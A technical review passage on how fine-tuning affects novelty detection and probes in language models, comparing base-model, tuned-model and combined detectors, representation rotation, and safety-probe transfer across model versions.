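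Two kinds of probe help to tell whether information is lost or rearranged. Researchers train a new probe on the tuned model's vectors. They also take an old probe, trained on the base model's vectors, and apply it unchanged to the tuned model.

| Length information | New probe | Old probe | Refitted distance detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gone | Fails | Fails | Can't use it |
| Faint | Works | May work | Mostly misses it |
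| Rotated | Works | Gets worse as the angle grows | Works as before, if the whole space rotated |

When a new probe fails, the information may still be present but no longer linearly separable, as Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*. Most probes are linear, so they can miss such information.

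### Why a probe can succeed where a distance score fails

A probe learns from labeled examples of in-domain and out-of-domain text, so it can find the one direction that separates them. A novelty detector usually has only in-domain examples, and a distance score adds up differences along every direction.

Suppose in-domain texts follow a Gaussian distribution in 768 dimensions, and foreign texts follow the same distribution except for a shift along one direction. Let *d*′ be the size of the shift in standard deviations. A probe that has found this direction reaches

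AUROC = Φ(*d*′ / √2)

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The Mahalanobis score of an in-domain text averages 768, with a standard deviation of 39, and the shift raises a foreign text's average by only *d*′².

| Shift *d*′ | Probe AUROC | Mahalanobis AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.998 | 0.61 |

If fine-tuning shrank the shift from 10 to 4, the probe would work almost as well as before, but the detector's performance would fall most of the way to chance. Real vectors aren't Gaussian, so the exact figures won't carry over, but a distance detector may still be unable to use a property that a probe can find.

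### Linguistic probes before and after tuning

Merchant and colleagues trained probes on BERT before and after fine-tuning it on MNLI, SQuAD and dependency parsing. The probes were small neural networks that predicted eight linguistic properties, such as a word's part of speech or whether two phrases refer to the same thing. After fine-tuning, 21 of the 24 scores were lower, by 0.17 to 2.90 points out of 100. The largest change was a 4.35-point gain in identifying grammatical phrases, in the model fine-tuned on parsing. Fine-tuning the same model again with a different random seed moved the scores by about 0.7 points, so many of the drops could be noise.

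Some of the drops look larger when compared with how much BERT's layers add to probe scores. Probes on the vectors entering the first layer, which contain no context, scored only 6 to 24 points below probes on the full model. For labeling who did what to whom, the gap was 13.57 points, and SQuAD tuning removed 2.90 of those points, or about a fifth, though most of the information was still available.

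Another of their probes looks for grammar in the distances between words. It learns a matrix *B* such that

‖*B*(*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ)‖²

matches the number of steps between words *i* and *j* in the sentence's grammatical tree. *B* can magnify faint directions and suppress the rest, which an ordinary distance score can't do. After MNLI and SQuAD tuning, this probe got slightly worse, mainly in the last layer.

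Chen and colleagues saw a clearer decline in RoBERTa. They saved the model at several points while fine-tuning it on SST-2 and trained two probes on each saved version, one to predict a sentence's length and the other to predict whether two neighboring words had been swapped. As fine-tuning went on, both probes became less accurate, detection of IMDB reviews got worse, and sentiment accuracy rose.

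These findings are compatible. Merchant's probes mostly tested properties of words and phrases, using the vectors of those words, while Chen's tested properties of a whole sentence, using a single vector for it. Training on sentiment directly changes that single vector. Merchant's eight properties did not include length or swapped words, and the three tasks did not include sentiment.

Mosbach and colleagues help connect the two studies because they applied the swapped-word probe to three models after fine-tuning on CoLA and on SST-2. Word order matters for CoLA, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, but much less for SST-2, where the task is to classify sentiment. The table gives the change in probe accuracy, in percentage points, averaged over layers 7 to 12.

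| Model | CoLA, first token | CoLA, average of tokens | SST-2, first token | SST-2, average of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | +4.73 | +1.45 | −4.63 | −3.24 |
| RoBERTa | +5.35 | +1.74 | −7.22 | −4.87 |
| ALBERT | +3.39 | +0.66 | −5.15 | −2.73 |

Whether word order becomes easier or harder to recover depends on the fine-tuning task. After tuning on SST-2, recovery drops more for the first token's vector than for the average of all tokens' vectors, so some of the information missing from the first token's vector remains elsewhere in the layer. In RoBERTa's lower layers, the averaged vectors lost only 0.23 points.

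In a further test, Mosbach and colleagues reattached the original output layer, which predicts masked words, to the tuned models. Its predictions got worse, more so after SST-2 than after CoLA, and replacing tuned layers with the original ones showed that the damage came from the last few layers. But like a probe trained on the original model, the original output layer would fail whether fine-tuning rotated the representations or removed information from them, so this test can't distinguish the two.

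### Whether losing length information causes the failure

IMDB reviews are about twelve times as long as SST-2 texts, so losing length information could plausibly make them harder to detect. But any two quantities that decline steadily during training will be correlated, whether or not one affects the other. Chen and colleagues call their result a correlation.

Performance on the swapped-word probe declines alongside detection, even though sensitivity to swapped words is unlikely to be what separates IMDB reviews from SST-2, since the reviews don't contain shuffled words. This suggests a broad change in the vectors, and losing length information may be only one part of it.

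Chen and colleagues went beyond correlation by fine-tuning in three ways meant to preserve pretrained features: using an optimizer designed to reduce forgetting (RecAdam), setting a learning rate ten times higher for the head, and training the head before the rest of the model (LP-FT). The table gives the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR95.

| Model | New sources | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 30% | 71% |
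| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81% | 34% |
| RecAdam | 78% | 33% |
| Higher head learning rate | 76% | 32% |
| LP-FT | 60% | 42% |

LP-FT undid about 40% of the damage to detection on new sources but made detection somewhat worse on new classes. This is causal evidence that the way a model is fine-tuned affects detection, and it is consistent with distorted features being responsible. It doesn't show that length in particular is responsible, because all three methods constrain many features at once.

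A more direct test would be to remove the length direction from the untuned vectors and check whether detection of IMDB falls to the tuned model's level. Another would be to train a new probe to separate SST-2 from IMDB in the tuned model. If the probe succeeded, the information that distinguishes the two sources would still be there, but the distance score would not be using it. Chen's probes tested for length and word order, but not for source.

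### Rotated directions in larger models

The best evidence on rotation comes from safety probes, which developers use to flag harmful requests. Tsatsos (2026) trained such probes on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each (*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*). One was a reasoning model that DeepSeek distilled from its larger R1 model by fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 examples curated with R1. The other was the original developer's chat model.

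The training prompts came from XSTest, which pairs safe and unsafe requests that use similar words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?". The probe's input was the average vector of a prompt's last eight tokens at one layer. Tsatsos also calculated a safety direction for each model, from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. He then measured the angle between the base model's direction and its successor's.

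| Base model | AUROC on base model | Distilled: rotation | Distilled: AUROC change | Chat: rotation | Chat: AUROC change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

Rotations of 17 to 35 degrees changed the AUROC by only −0.011 to +0.027. Geometry explains much of why the change was so small. If safe and unsafe prompts form two equally round clouds and the line between their centres rotates by an angle θ, the old probe keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation *d*′. For the distilled Llama, a new probe reached an AUROC of 0.930, which corresponds to a *d*′ of 2.09. At 35.1 degrees, the old probe should keep 82% of this, or 1.71, which corresponds to an AUROC of 0.886; the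 measured value was 0.897.

In all four distilled models, the old probe kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than the 82% to 86% that the angle predicts. A probe's score is *w* · *x* + *b*, so movement at right angles to its weights *w* doesn't change the score, and part of the rotation may lie in such directions. Tsatsos treats this explanation as exploratory. The chat models showed no consistent pattern.

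The table also doesn't show all of the loss from reusing the old probe, because the successors separate safe from unsafe prompts slightly better than the base models do. The old probe was slightly worse than a new probe trained on the same successor in all eight cases, by 0.006 to 0.033.

Tsatsos built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How", and distillation rotated them by amounts similar to the safety direction's rotation. The prompt-length direction rotated more than the safety direction in all four families. A change in the prompt-length direction therefore doesn't show that the model has lost information about length.

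A probe trained on a model's original vectors can fail on its adapted ones, even when the weights stay the same. When Aleksandrov and colleagues adapted Gemma 2 through its prompt alone, a probe that scored 0.77 to 0.83 on the original vectors scored between 0.16 and 0.73 on the adapted ones. Padding the prompt without adapting the model lowered the scores similarly, so an old probe's failure doesn't show that the model has learned anything.

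### How much the safety probe relies on alarming words

Part of what survived may reflect alarming wording rather than harm. On XSTest, the best text-only classifier reached an AUROC of 0.728, well below the probes. Tsatsos then tested the same probes on OR-Bench, where the safe prompts sound harmful. The base-model probes fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 29% to 42% of the safe prompts as unsafe.

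The same probes, applied unchanged to the distilled models, flagged 38% to 68% of these benign prompts, although their AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most 0.042. The scores had all risen together, which doesn't affect AUROC because it depends only on how a probe ranks prompts. Anyone reusing an old probe therefore needs to set its threshold again.

Changing the test prompts also affected the probes' AUROC far more than changing the model did. The base probes' AUROC was roughly 0.09 to 0.24 lower on OR-Bench than on XSTest, while applying them to a successor model changed it by at most 0.053 on either set.

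### Why two studies of reinforcement learning disagree

*Beyond Fixed Directions* (Nabi, 2026) reports a much larger rotation after reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards for its answers. Nabi compared Qwen3-0.6B with a public version trained on grade-school math problems using GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The direction separating reasoning questions from factual ones differed between the two models by about 63 degrees (average cosine 0.453). Newly trained probes still separated the two kinds of question perfectly in both models.

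That perfect score is weak evidence that the model's representation of reasoning survived, because a classifier based on word counts reached 0.991 on the same questions. Nabi also never applied the old direction to the new model, where it might have worked fairly well despite the rotation. An AUROC of 0.9999 corresponds to a *d*′ of about 5.3, and keeping 45% of that would still give an AUROC of 0.95 if the activations in each class varied equally in all directions.

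Tsatsos saw almost no change in the representations of other models trained only by reinforcement learning. In a preliminary run, the cosine between a prompt's vectors in the trained and base models averaged at least 0.9998, and the cosine between the two models' safety directions was at least 0.999. Tsatsos left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to test whether probes still work after a model's representations change.

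The choice of labels can't explain the contrast, because a measure that ignores labels differs just as sharply. In Nabi's model, the average cosine between a question's old and new vectors was 0.49 at the last layer. Even Tsatsos's distilled models stayed between 0.79 and 0.96 in the same preliminary run. Several other differences could matter:

- Nabi's model has 0.6 billion parameters, while Tsatsos's have 7 to 32 billion.
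- Nabi did not train the checkpoint and doesn't know its learning rate, number of steps or other settings.
- Nabi used the last token of a formatted prompt, while Tsatsos's main study averaged the last eight tokens of plain text.
- Nabi describes no rescaling of coordinates. Tsatsos found that without it, a few very large coordinates made the cosines unstable, ranging from 0.63 to 0.99 within one model.

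The rotation may also include the effect of all of Qwen's own post-training. This would happen if the GRPO checkpoint started from Qwen's post-trained model but Nabi compared it with the pretrained one. Pretrained Qwen3 models have "Base" in their names, as in Qwen3-8B-Base, but the checkpoint's name doesn't include it. A mismatch in starting weights would explain why so much changed, but it is only a possibility, because Nabi calls the starting point a base model.

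Other work makes Nabi's result look like the exception. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) tracked the same sparse-autoencoder features over 13 checkpoints of GRPO training. The changes were small and gradual, mostly affected about ten features, and were larger in later layers. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning created many features specific to the tuned model, while reinforcement learning largely kept the original ones. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found a similar contrast in behavior, with supervised fine-tuning changing safety and factuality more than reinforcement learning did.

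On balance, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning usually rotates directions much less than Nabi found. Repeating Nabi's measurements at every step of a documented training run, with control directions and an old probe, could settle the question.

### Text tokens and the answer position

A probe's results could depend heavily on which tokens it reads. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, using probes to predict whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Some probes read the average vector of the text's own tokens, and others read the vector of the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer.

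On the text's own tokens, old probes lost at most 0.15 in *d*′ on average at any depth. At the last token, they lost 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For comparison, a fall in *d*′ from 2.5 to 1.0 lowers AUROC from 0.96 to 0.76. Many of the probes on text tokens already had the highest score the test could measure, so their small losses are weaker evidence of stability. But on short chat messages, where the probes scored below that maximum, the largest loss was still only 0.16.

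New probes at the last token also did worse on at least one set of texts in four of the six families, with *d*′ falling by 0.4 to 0.9. Post-training therefore rearranged the information at that token and made some of it harder to recover.

Laubrock also swapped vectors between the base and fine-tuned versions of two of the models. At layer 16, swapping the vectors of the text's tokens barely changed the models' judgments, but swapping those of the question and answer cue after the text transferred the difference in judgments between the two versions. In one model, the text tokens did contribute at lower layers.

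A detector that uses the last token of a formatted prompt may therefore be using the vectors that post-training changes most, while one that averages the text's own tokens might be using vectors that are almost unchanged in the same model. This needs to be tested separately, because Laubrock did not test novelty detection and the classifiers in the earlier RoBERTa studies base their output on the first token.

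### Reusing sparse autoencoders

Reusing a sparse autoencoder is a broader test than reusing a probe, because its dictionary has to reconstruct the whole vector, while a probe reads only one property. Tsatsos cites a 2024 test by Kissane and colleagues, who applied a dictionary trained on the base version of Mistral-7B to its chat version. The base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of the chat model's next-word prediction performance, compared with 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model. The same approach worked poorly on the first-generation Gemma 2B, a smaller model.

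Galichin and colleagues (2026), also cited by Tsatsos, found that base-model dictionaries reconstructed chat models' vectors 7% to 8% worse across Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The features remained relevant in the chat models but activated in different patterns. A novelty detector that relies on which features are active together could therefore need refitting even when the old dictionary still works.

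## The case for judging novelty with the base model

A developer who fine-tunes a classifier still has the base model, and can use it to decide which inputs are novel while the tuned model classifies them. The argument for doing so draws mainly on the RoBERTa results of Uppaal and colleagues and Chen and colleagues:

1. Fine-tuning on a classification task arranges the vectors by label.
2. The signs that a text is foreign, such as its source, style or length, are mostly not differences between labels.
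3. Distances between the tuned model's vectors therefore give those signs too little weight.
4. The base model, which has had no training on the labels, still represents them.
5. So the developer should score novelty with the base model's vectors.

Judging novelty with the base model works well for a RoBERTa classifier that receives text from new sources, but less well as a general rule, because most of the claims supporting it hold only under certain conditions.

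### Where the argument breaks down

Fine-tuning on class labels trains a model to represent the kinds of differences that separate classes. A text from a new class differs from the known classes in the same kind of way, so fine-tuning helps to detect it.

Distances also don't necessarily underweight a feature that the labels ignore. Suppose foreign texts lie four standard deviations from familiar ones along a direction that reflects length. If training halves every vector's component along that direction, the gap and the standard deviation both halve. The foreign texts are still four standard deviations away, so their Mahalanobis score doesn't change. A nearest-neighbor score, which doesn't rescale directions, would lose some of the signal.

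This kind of fading should degrade Mahalanobis detectors less than nearest-neighbor ones, but fine-tuning degraded both about equally. On new sources, Chen and colleagues found that FPR95 rose from 30% to 81% with the Mahalanobis score and from 29% to 81% with the nearest-neighbor score. So fine-tuning must also have moved foreign texts closer to familiar ones, relative to the familiar texts' spread, or added unrelated variation along the directions that used to separate them.

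The harm from fine-tuning depends on the training objective, even when the labels stay the same. Chen and colleagues trained some models with an additional margin loss, which pulls texts of the same class together and penalises any two texts from different classes that are closer than the most distant same-class pair in the batch. FPR95 fell from 81% to 52% on new sources and rose by less than 4 points on new classes. With a supervised contrastive loss, which also rewards tight and separate classes, FPR95 on new sources was still 83%. How well a detector works therefore doesn't depend only on whether the vectors are grouped by label. The margin loss didn't work reliably, though. With SST-2 as the training data, it cut FPR95 on IMDB reviews from 91% to 33%, but a model trained with it on Wikipedia comments still accepted 97% of tweets.

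The base model of standard RoBERTa keeps the signs that a text is out-of-domain, but BERT and RoBERTa-large were only about half as good at recognising new sources. The fine-tuned model may also keep these signs in its lower layers, in which case the developer doesn't need the base model to find them.

### Unfamiliar text and wrong answers

Scoring novelty with the base model makes sense only if the developer wants to reject unfamiliar text. If a base-model detector flagged every IMDB review, it would reject more than eleven correct answers from Arora and colleagues' SST-2 classifier for every error it prevented.

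The base model's score depends on the text and the reference data, not on the classifier. A detector using this score would flag the same reviews for a classifier that is 92% accurate on IMDB reviews as for one that is 60% accurate. It would also miss most of the classifier's errors on familiar text. Uppaal and colleagues' IMDB classifier got about 6% of ordinary IMDB reviews wrong, and those reviews need not look unfamiliar.

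Uppaal and colleagues distinguish their task from selective prediction, in which a model answers as many inputs as it can, including out-of-domain ones, while keeping its accuracy high. They acknowledge that rejecting all out-of-domain text is more conservative, but defend it for high-risk uses where an expert can review whatever the detector flags. That is reasonable for such uses, but for a system that sorts film reviews, selective prediction is probably closer to what the developer wants.

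### When the reference statistics go stale

A distance detector relies on reference statistics (the class centres, the covariance and the threshold) computed from one particular model's vectors for familiar texts. If a developer fine-tunes that model and keeps the old statistics, the detector will compare new vectors with an outdated description of familiar text.

In an invented one-dimensional example, the base model gives familiar texts values around 0 and foreign texts values around −3, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The detector flags any text whose value is more than 1.96 from 0. Fine-tuning then moves the familiar texts to around 3 and leaves the foreign texts where they were.

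| Vectors | Reference statistics | Familiar texts flagged | Foreign texts flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 5% | 85% | 0.97 |
| Tuned | Base (stale) | 85% | 85% | 0.50 |
| Tuned | Tuned | 5% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 1 |

If the detector still uses statistics from before fine-tuning, it flags 85% of ordinary inputs. It also can't rank texts by novelty, because ordinary and novel texts now both lie about 3 units from the old centre. Yet fine-tuning has doubled the distance between the two groups, and a refitted detector separates them almost perfectly. In-domain text usually moves the most, so familiar inputs are especially likely to trigger false alarms when the statistics are out of date.

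Both research groups computed the statistics separately for each model, so stale statistics don't explain the RoBERTa results. But a detector can easily be left with stale statistics when one team maintains it and another updates the model. A simple check is to run held-out familiar texts through the detector. If the threshold is meant to accept 95% of them and the detector flags far more than 5%, the statistics need refitting.

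The alternative is to keep using the base model's vectors and statistics. With LoRA, this doesn't require storing a second full model, but it does require a second pass over each text.

### Combining the two models

A developer rarely knows in advance whether novel inputs will come from new sources or new classes. Chen and colleagues therefore combined both models in a score they call GNOME. If *M*(*x*) is the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class centre, the score is

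GNOME(*x*) = ½ [ (*M*_base(*x*) − *μ*_base) / *σ*_base + (*M*_tuned(*x*) − *μ*_tuned) / *σ*_tuned ]

where *μ* and *σ* are the mean and standard deviation of each distance on held-out familiar texts. The rescaling stops the model with larger distances from dominating the average.

Suppose the two rescaled distances are independent and normally distributed for familiar texts. Their average then has a standard deviation of 0.71, and a threshold of 1.16 accepts 95% of familiar texts. The detector flags a foreign review that scores 6 in the base model and 0 in the tuned model, since the average is 3. It also flags a request from a new class that scores 0 and 5, which averages 2.5. But it accepts a text that scores 2 in one model and 0 in the other, because the average is only 1. A detector using only the more sensitive model would flag any text that scores above 1.64.

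The table compares GNOME with the other methods that Chen and colleagues ran on the same eight dataset pairs. It lists each method's average FPR95 and its resource use relative to a tuned classifier with its own Mahalanobis detector.

| Method | New sources | New classes | Additional cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.0% | 33.9% | None |
| Base model | 29.9% | 70.7% | One more pass per text |
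| RecAdam | 78.4% | 33.1% | A different optimizer |
| Tenfold learning rate for the head | 76.2% | 31.6% | None |
| LP-FT | 60.3% | 41.6% | Training the head first |
| Margin loss | 51.7% | 37.6% | An additional loss term |
| Five tuned models combined | 80.6% | 30.1% | Four more models to train and run |
| GNOME | 36.9% | 36.1% | One more pass per text |

GNOME performs nearly as well as the better single model on each kind of shift. Combining five tuned models takes much more compute and doesn't help with new sources, so GNOME's gain comes from the difference between its two models rather than from averaging alone.

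These figures also show when it would be better to use one model alone. If a share *s* of the novel texts come from new sources and the rest from new classes, the base model accepts fewer of them than GNOME when

29.9*s* + 70.7(1 − *s*) < 36.9*s* + 36.1(1 − *s*)

which requires *s* to be above about 83%. By the same calculation, the tuned model alone beats GNOME only when *s* is below about 5%. The exact cut-offs depend on these eight pairs, but a developer would need to be fairly sure which kind of novelty to expect before choosing a single model.

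The averages don't show how widely results differed between dataset pairs. GNOME accepted almost none of the IMDB reviews when the training data was SST-2, but it accepted 53% of Wikipedia comments after training on tweets and 86% of tweets after training on Wikipedia comments. The base model was already weak on those last two pairs, so there was less detection ability for GNOME to recover. With BERT, GNOME's FPR95 on new sources was 65%.

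Leaving out the rescaling improved FPR95 on new classes by about 3 points and worsened it on new sources by 7. Joining or averaging the two models' vectors before computing a single distance worked worse than averaging the scores, and raised FPR95 on new classes by more than 20 points.

### Stopping early or constraining the training

Early stopping is the remedy that takes the least computation, because it shortens training. Uppaal and colleagues recommend it for developers who want one model to both classify text and detect out-of-domain text. It can lower classification accuracy if the model learns the task slowly. The table shows classification accuracy and the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 after different numbers of passes through the training data with cross-entropy loss.

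| Passes | IMDB accuracy | FPR95 on SST-2 | Newsgroup accuracy | FPR95 on RTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 25% | 79.1% | 22% |
| 3 | 93.7% | 34% | 84.0% | 23% |
| 9 | 94.1% | 60% | 85.8% | 27% |

On the film reviews, stopping after one pass lowers accuracy very little. But developers often keep the version that classifies best, which here would be the one after nine passes. On the newsgroup posts, stopping after one pass reduces FPR95 by 5 points but lowers accuracy by almost 7 points, which is a much worse trade-off.

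Early stopping also can't undo the damage from the first pass of fine-tuning. Before that pass, the detector missed almost nothing on either pair. Early stopping suits a developer whose classifier learns quickly and who can tolerate missing a quarter of the foreign texts. It loses little on new classes, because the nearest-neighbor detector made all its gains there in the first pass.

Of the training methods that limit how far the features move, only LP-FT made much difference, and it improved results on new sources but worsened them on new classes. Its FPR95, averaged over both kinds of shift, was 50.9%, compared with 50.3% for the base model and 57.4% for ordinary fine-tuning. LP-FT is therefore a compromise between the two models, whereas GNOME combines much of what each does well.

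A 2026 method applies a more targeted constraint to larger models. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the singular value decomposition of each pretrained weight matrix *W*₀, which lists the matrix's input and output directions in order of how strongly it amplifies them. The method adds a penalty to the training loss:

*λ* ‖ *U*ₖᵀ (*W* − *W*₀) *V*ₖ ‖²

*V*ₖ and *U*ₖ hold the top *k* input and output directions, *W* is the current matrix, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Training can change how the matrix acts on other directions without penalty. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and the default *k* of 768, the penalty covers a block of about 590,000 numbers, or 3.5% of the matrix's size.

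The experiments used Llama and Qwen models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on math. With the penalty, the average vectors for various benchmarks generally stayed closer to the base model's, at least in a two-dimensional projection. Math scores were 0.3 to 1.4 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning, and scores on other tasks were 0.1 to 1.6 points higher. Training used 6% more GPU time, and peak allocated memory was about 63% higher.

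These experiments measure "out-of-domain" performance as accuracy on tasks other than math, not as novelty detection. Keeping a model closer to its base should preserve more of the base model's sensitivity to new sources, but LP-FT is also meant to keep the model close to its base and it weakened detection of new classes, so this penalty might too. A detector's performance also depends on how individual texts are arranged, which average vectors don't show. The method is worth testing for detection, but there is no evidence yet that it helps.

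### Averaging over layers and tokens

The tuned model's own lower layers may make the base model unnecessary. In *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa in the ordinary way and changed only the vector they gave to the Mahalanobis detector. They averaged the vectors of all tokens in all twelve layers instead of using the first token's vector from the last layer. This method, which they call Avg-Avg, needs no second model and adds almost no computation, because the model already computes these vectors.

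Averaging over all tokens and all layers lowered the average FPR95 across four training sets from 17.4% to 3.1%. Averaging only the last layer's tokens gave 14.8%, and averaging only the first token's vector across all layers gave 13.3%. A plausible reason is that fine-tuning changes the lower layers least, and the average of their token vectors retains a lot of information about a text's vocabulary. In those layers, the first token's vector contains less information about the rest of the text.

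The 2022 and 2023 papers by Chen's group report identical results for the ordinary tuned detector on two training sets, so it is reasonable to compare their other results on those sets. The out-of-domain texts come from different tasks, and the figures are average FPR95 values.

| Detector | Trained on SST-2 | Trained on 20 Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned model, ordinary vector | 48.8% | 15.8% |
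| Base model, ordinary vector | 35.8% | 0.01% |
| GNOME | 26.0% | 0.01% |
| Tuned model, Avg-Avg | 10.7% | 1.4% |

When SST-2 was the training data, a single tuned model with a better vector, Avg-Avg, beat both the base model and a combination of the base and tuned models. This seriously weakens the argument that novelty detection needs the base model. The tuned model still held most of the useful information, but the usual detector used the wrong vector. Neither paper tested Avg-Avg on the base model, though, so the base model might improve too.

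Avg-Avg mainly helps detect text from new sources. AUROC for telling IMDB from SST-2 rose from 0.699 to 0.976, while on new news sections and new CLINC150 requests it rose by less than 0.005. Some of the gain on IMDB probably comes from differences in text length. Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict sentence length from the tuned model's vectors, and accuracy rose from 49% with the ordinary vector to 91% with Avg-Avg. On Customer Reviews, a set of product reviews, AUROC rose only from 0.755 to 0.823. If Chen and colleagues used the common version of that dataset, which consists of single sentences, length would have helped little there.

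### Comparing the two models' predictions

With a generative model, the developer can compare the probabilities that the base and tuned models give a text, without measuring distances between vectors at all. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, score a text by the ratio *p*_base(*x*) / *p*_tuned(*x*). Its logarithm is a sum over tokens:

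log ratio = Σₜ [ log *p*_base(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens) − log *p*_tuned(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens) ]

Fine-tuning raises the probability of text like the training data, so familiar text has a low ratio of base probability to tuned probability. If the tuned model gives each token of a familiar 100-token post 1.2 times its base probability, the log ratio is −100 × log 1.2, or about −18. If it gives each token of an unfamiliar 100-token post 0.9 times its base probability, the log ratio is about +11. With the same factor of 1.2, a familiar five-token text has a log ratio of only −0.9, so short texts are harder to classify.

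The tuned model's probability alone can be badly misleading. With newsgroup posts as the familiar text, Llama 2 7B almost always gave SST-2 reviews higher probabilities than the posts, for an AUROC of 0.008. The reviews are much shorter, and each additional token lowers a text's probability. Using the ratio between the tuned and base models' probabilities raised the AUROC to 1.000. It was also 1.000 on IMDB reviews, which are about as long as the posts, so the ratio's success doesn't depend only on length.

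The ratio needs no class labels, and it detected new classes well in two of three datasets. Its AUROC was 0.994 on ROSTD and 0.993 on SNIPS, another set of requests to a digital assistant, compared with 0.998 and 0.978 for a label-based Mahalanobis detector using a tuned encoder. On CLINC150, the ratio scored 0.917 and the label-based detector 0.982. Zhang and colleagues suggest that labels help more on CLINC150 because it has 150 classes. A 13-billion-parameter Llama did no better than the 7-billion-parameter one.

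The method assumes that out-of-domain text is ordinary language that the base model predicts well. Spam messages often contain deliberate misspellings, to which both models assign low probability. On a set of text-message spam, the ratio had an AUROC of 0.866, compared with 0.960 for the tuned model's probability alone. On the Enron emails, however, the ratio had 0.991 and the tuned model's probability had 0.721.

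The ratio also does poorly on short questions to a specialised assistant. With math problems as the familiar text, the ratio from a math-tuned Llama usually ranked general reading-comprehension questions as *more* familiar than the math problems, giving an AUROC of 0.21. This kind of fine-tuning often trains the model only on the answers, so it may do little to raise the probability of the questions. When Zhang and colleagues had the model write an answer first and computed the ratio on that answer, AUROC rose to 0.64. Computing the ratio on the answer given the question raised it to 0.74, but on a law-tuned model this method reached only 0.39, compared with 0.91 for the answer alone.

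Computing the ratio requires a pass through both models, and the question-answering version also requires generating an answer before deciding whether to reject the question. The ratio best suits developers who already have both versions of a generative model, receive reasonably long texts and have no class labels.

### Modelling typical text with other encoders

The argument for judging novelty with a model that wasn't trained on the task's labels also applies to models other than the classifier's own base. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) use three off-the-shelf text encoders to screen prompts sent to a language model. They flag any prompt that looks unlike the roughly 40,000 ordinary ones they collected, without training on harmful examples.

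For each encoder, the detector computes four numbers from nearest neighbors. One indicates whether a new prompt falls inside the neighborhood of any safe prompt, and another counts the safe prompts inside the new prompt's neighborhood. A simple density model fitted to safe prompts combines the resulting twelve numbers into one score. Two of the four numbers depend on the other prompts in the test batch, so a harmful prompt may get a different score in a batch of mostly ordinary prompts than in a batch of harmful ones.

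Ganguly and colleagues measure FPR95 in the opposite direction from the RoBERTa studies. Theirs is the share of safe prompts flagged when the detector catches 95% of harmful ones. On OffensEval, a set of offensive social-media posts, their detector's FPR95 was 2.0%, compared with 52% for the best competing system. But the safe prompts came from instruction datasets and the harmful texts came from OffensEval, so a detector could score well by distinguishing social-media posts from instructions, even if it didn't detect harm.

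The detector's failures fit that explanation. On XSTest, where the harmful requests are short and plainly worded, its AUROC was 0.58 or 0.68, depending on the density model. It was near 0.5 when the safe and harmful texts were both responses from the same collection of conversations. The detector's AUROC of 0.98 on harmful requests disguised as study questions counts against the explanation, though these requests may share a recognisable phrasing.

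When it checked every 20 generated tokens, the system added only 1.5% to the running time for 500 prompts and 6% for 5,000. The system suits an operator who can collect clean examples of ordinary use and expects most unwanted input to look different from them.

The choice of encoder matters as much as the choice between base and tuned models. Chen and colleagues also tested Sentence-BERT, an encoder trained to compare sentences, without tuning it on the classification task. Its FPR95 was 21% when SST-2 was the familiar text, better than untuned RoBERTa's 36%, but 3.6% when newsgroup posts were, worse than RoBERTa's 0.01%. When the familiar texts were short factual questions, another encoder, trained without labels, accepted 63% of foreign texts as familiar, compared with only 2% for a RoBERTa tuned to classify those questions.
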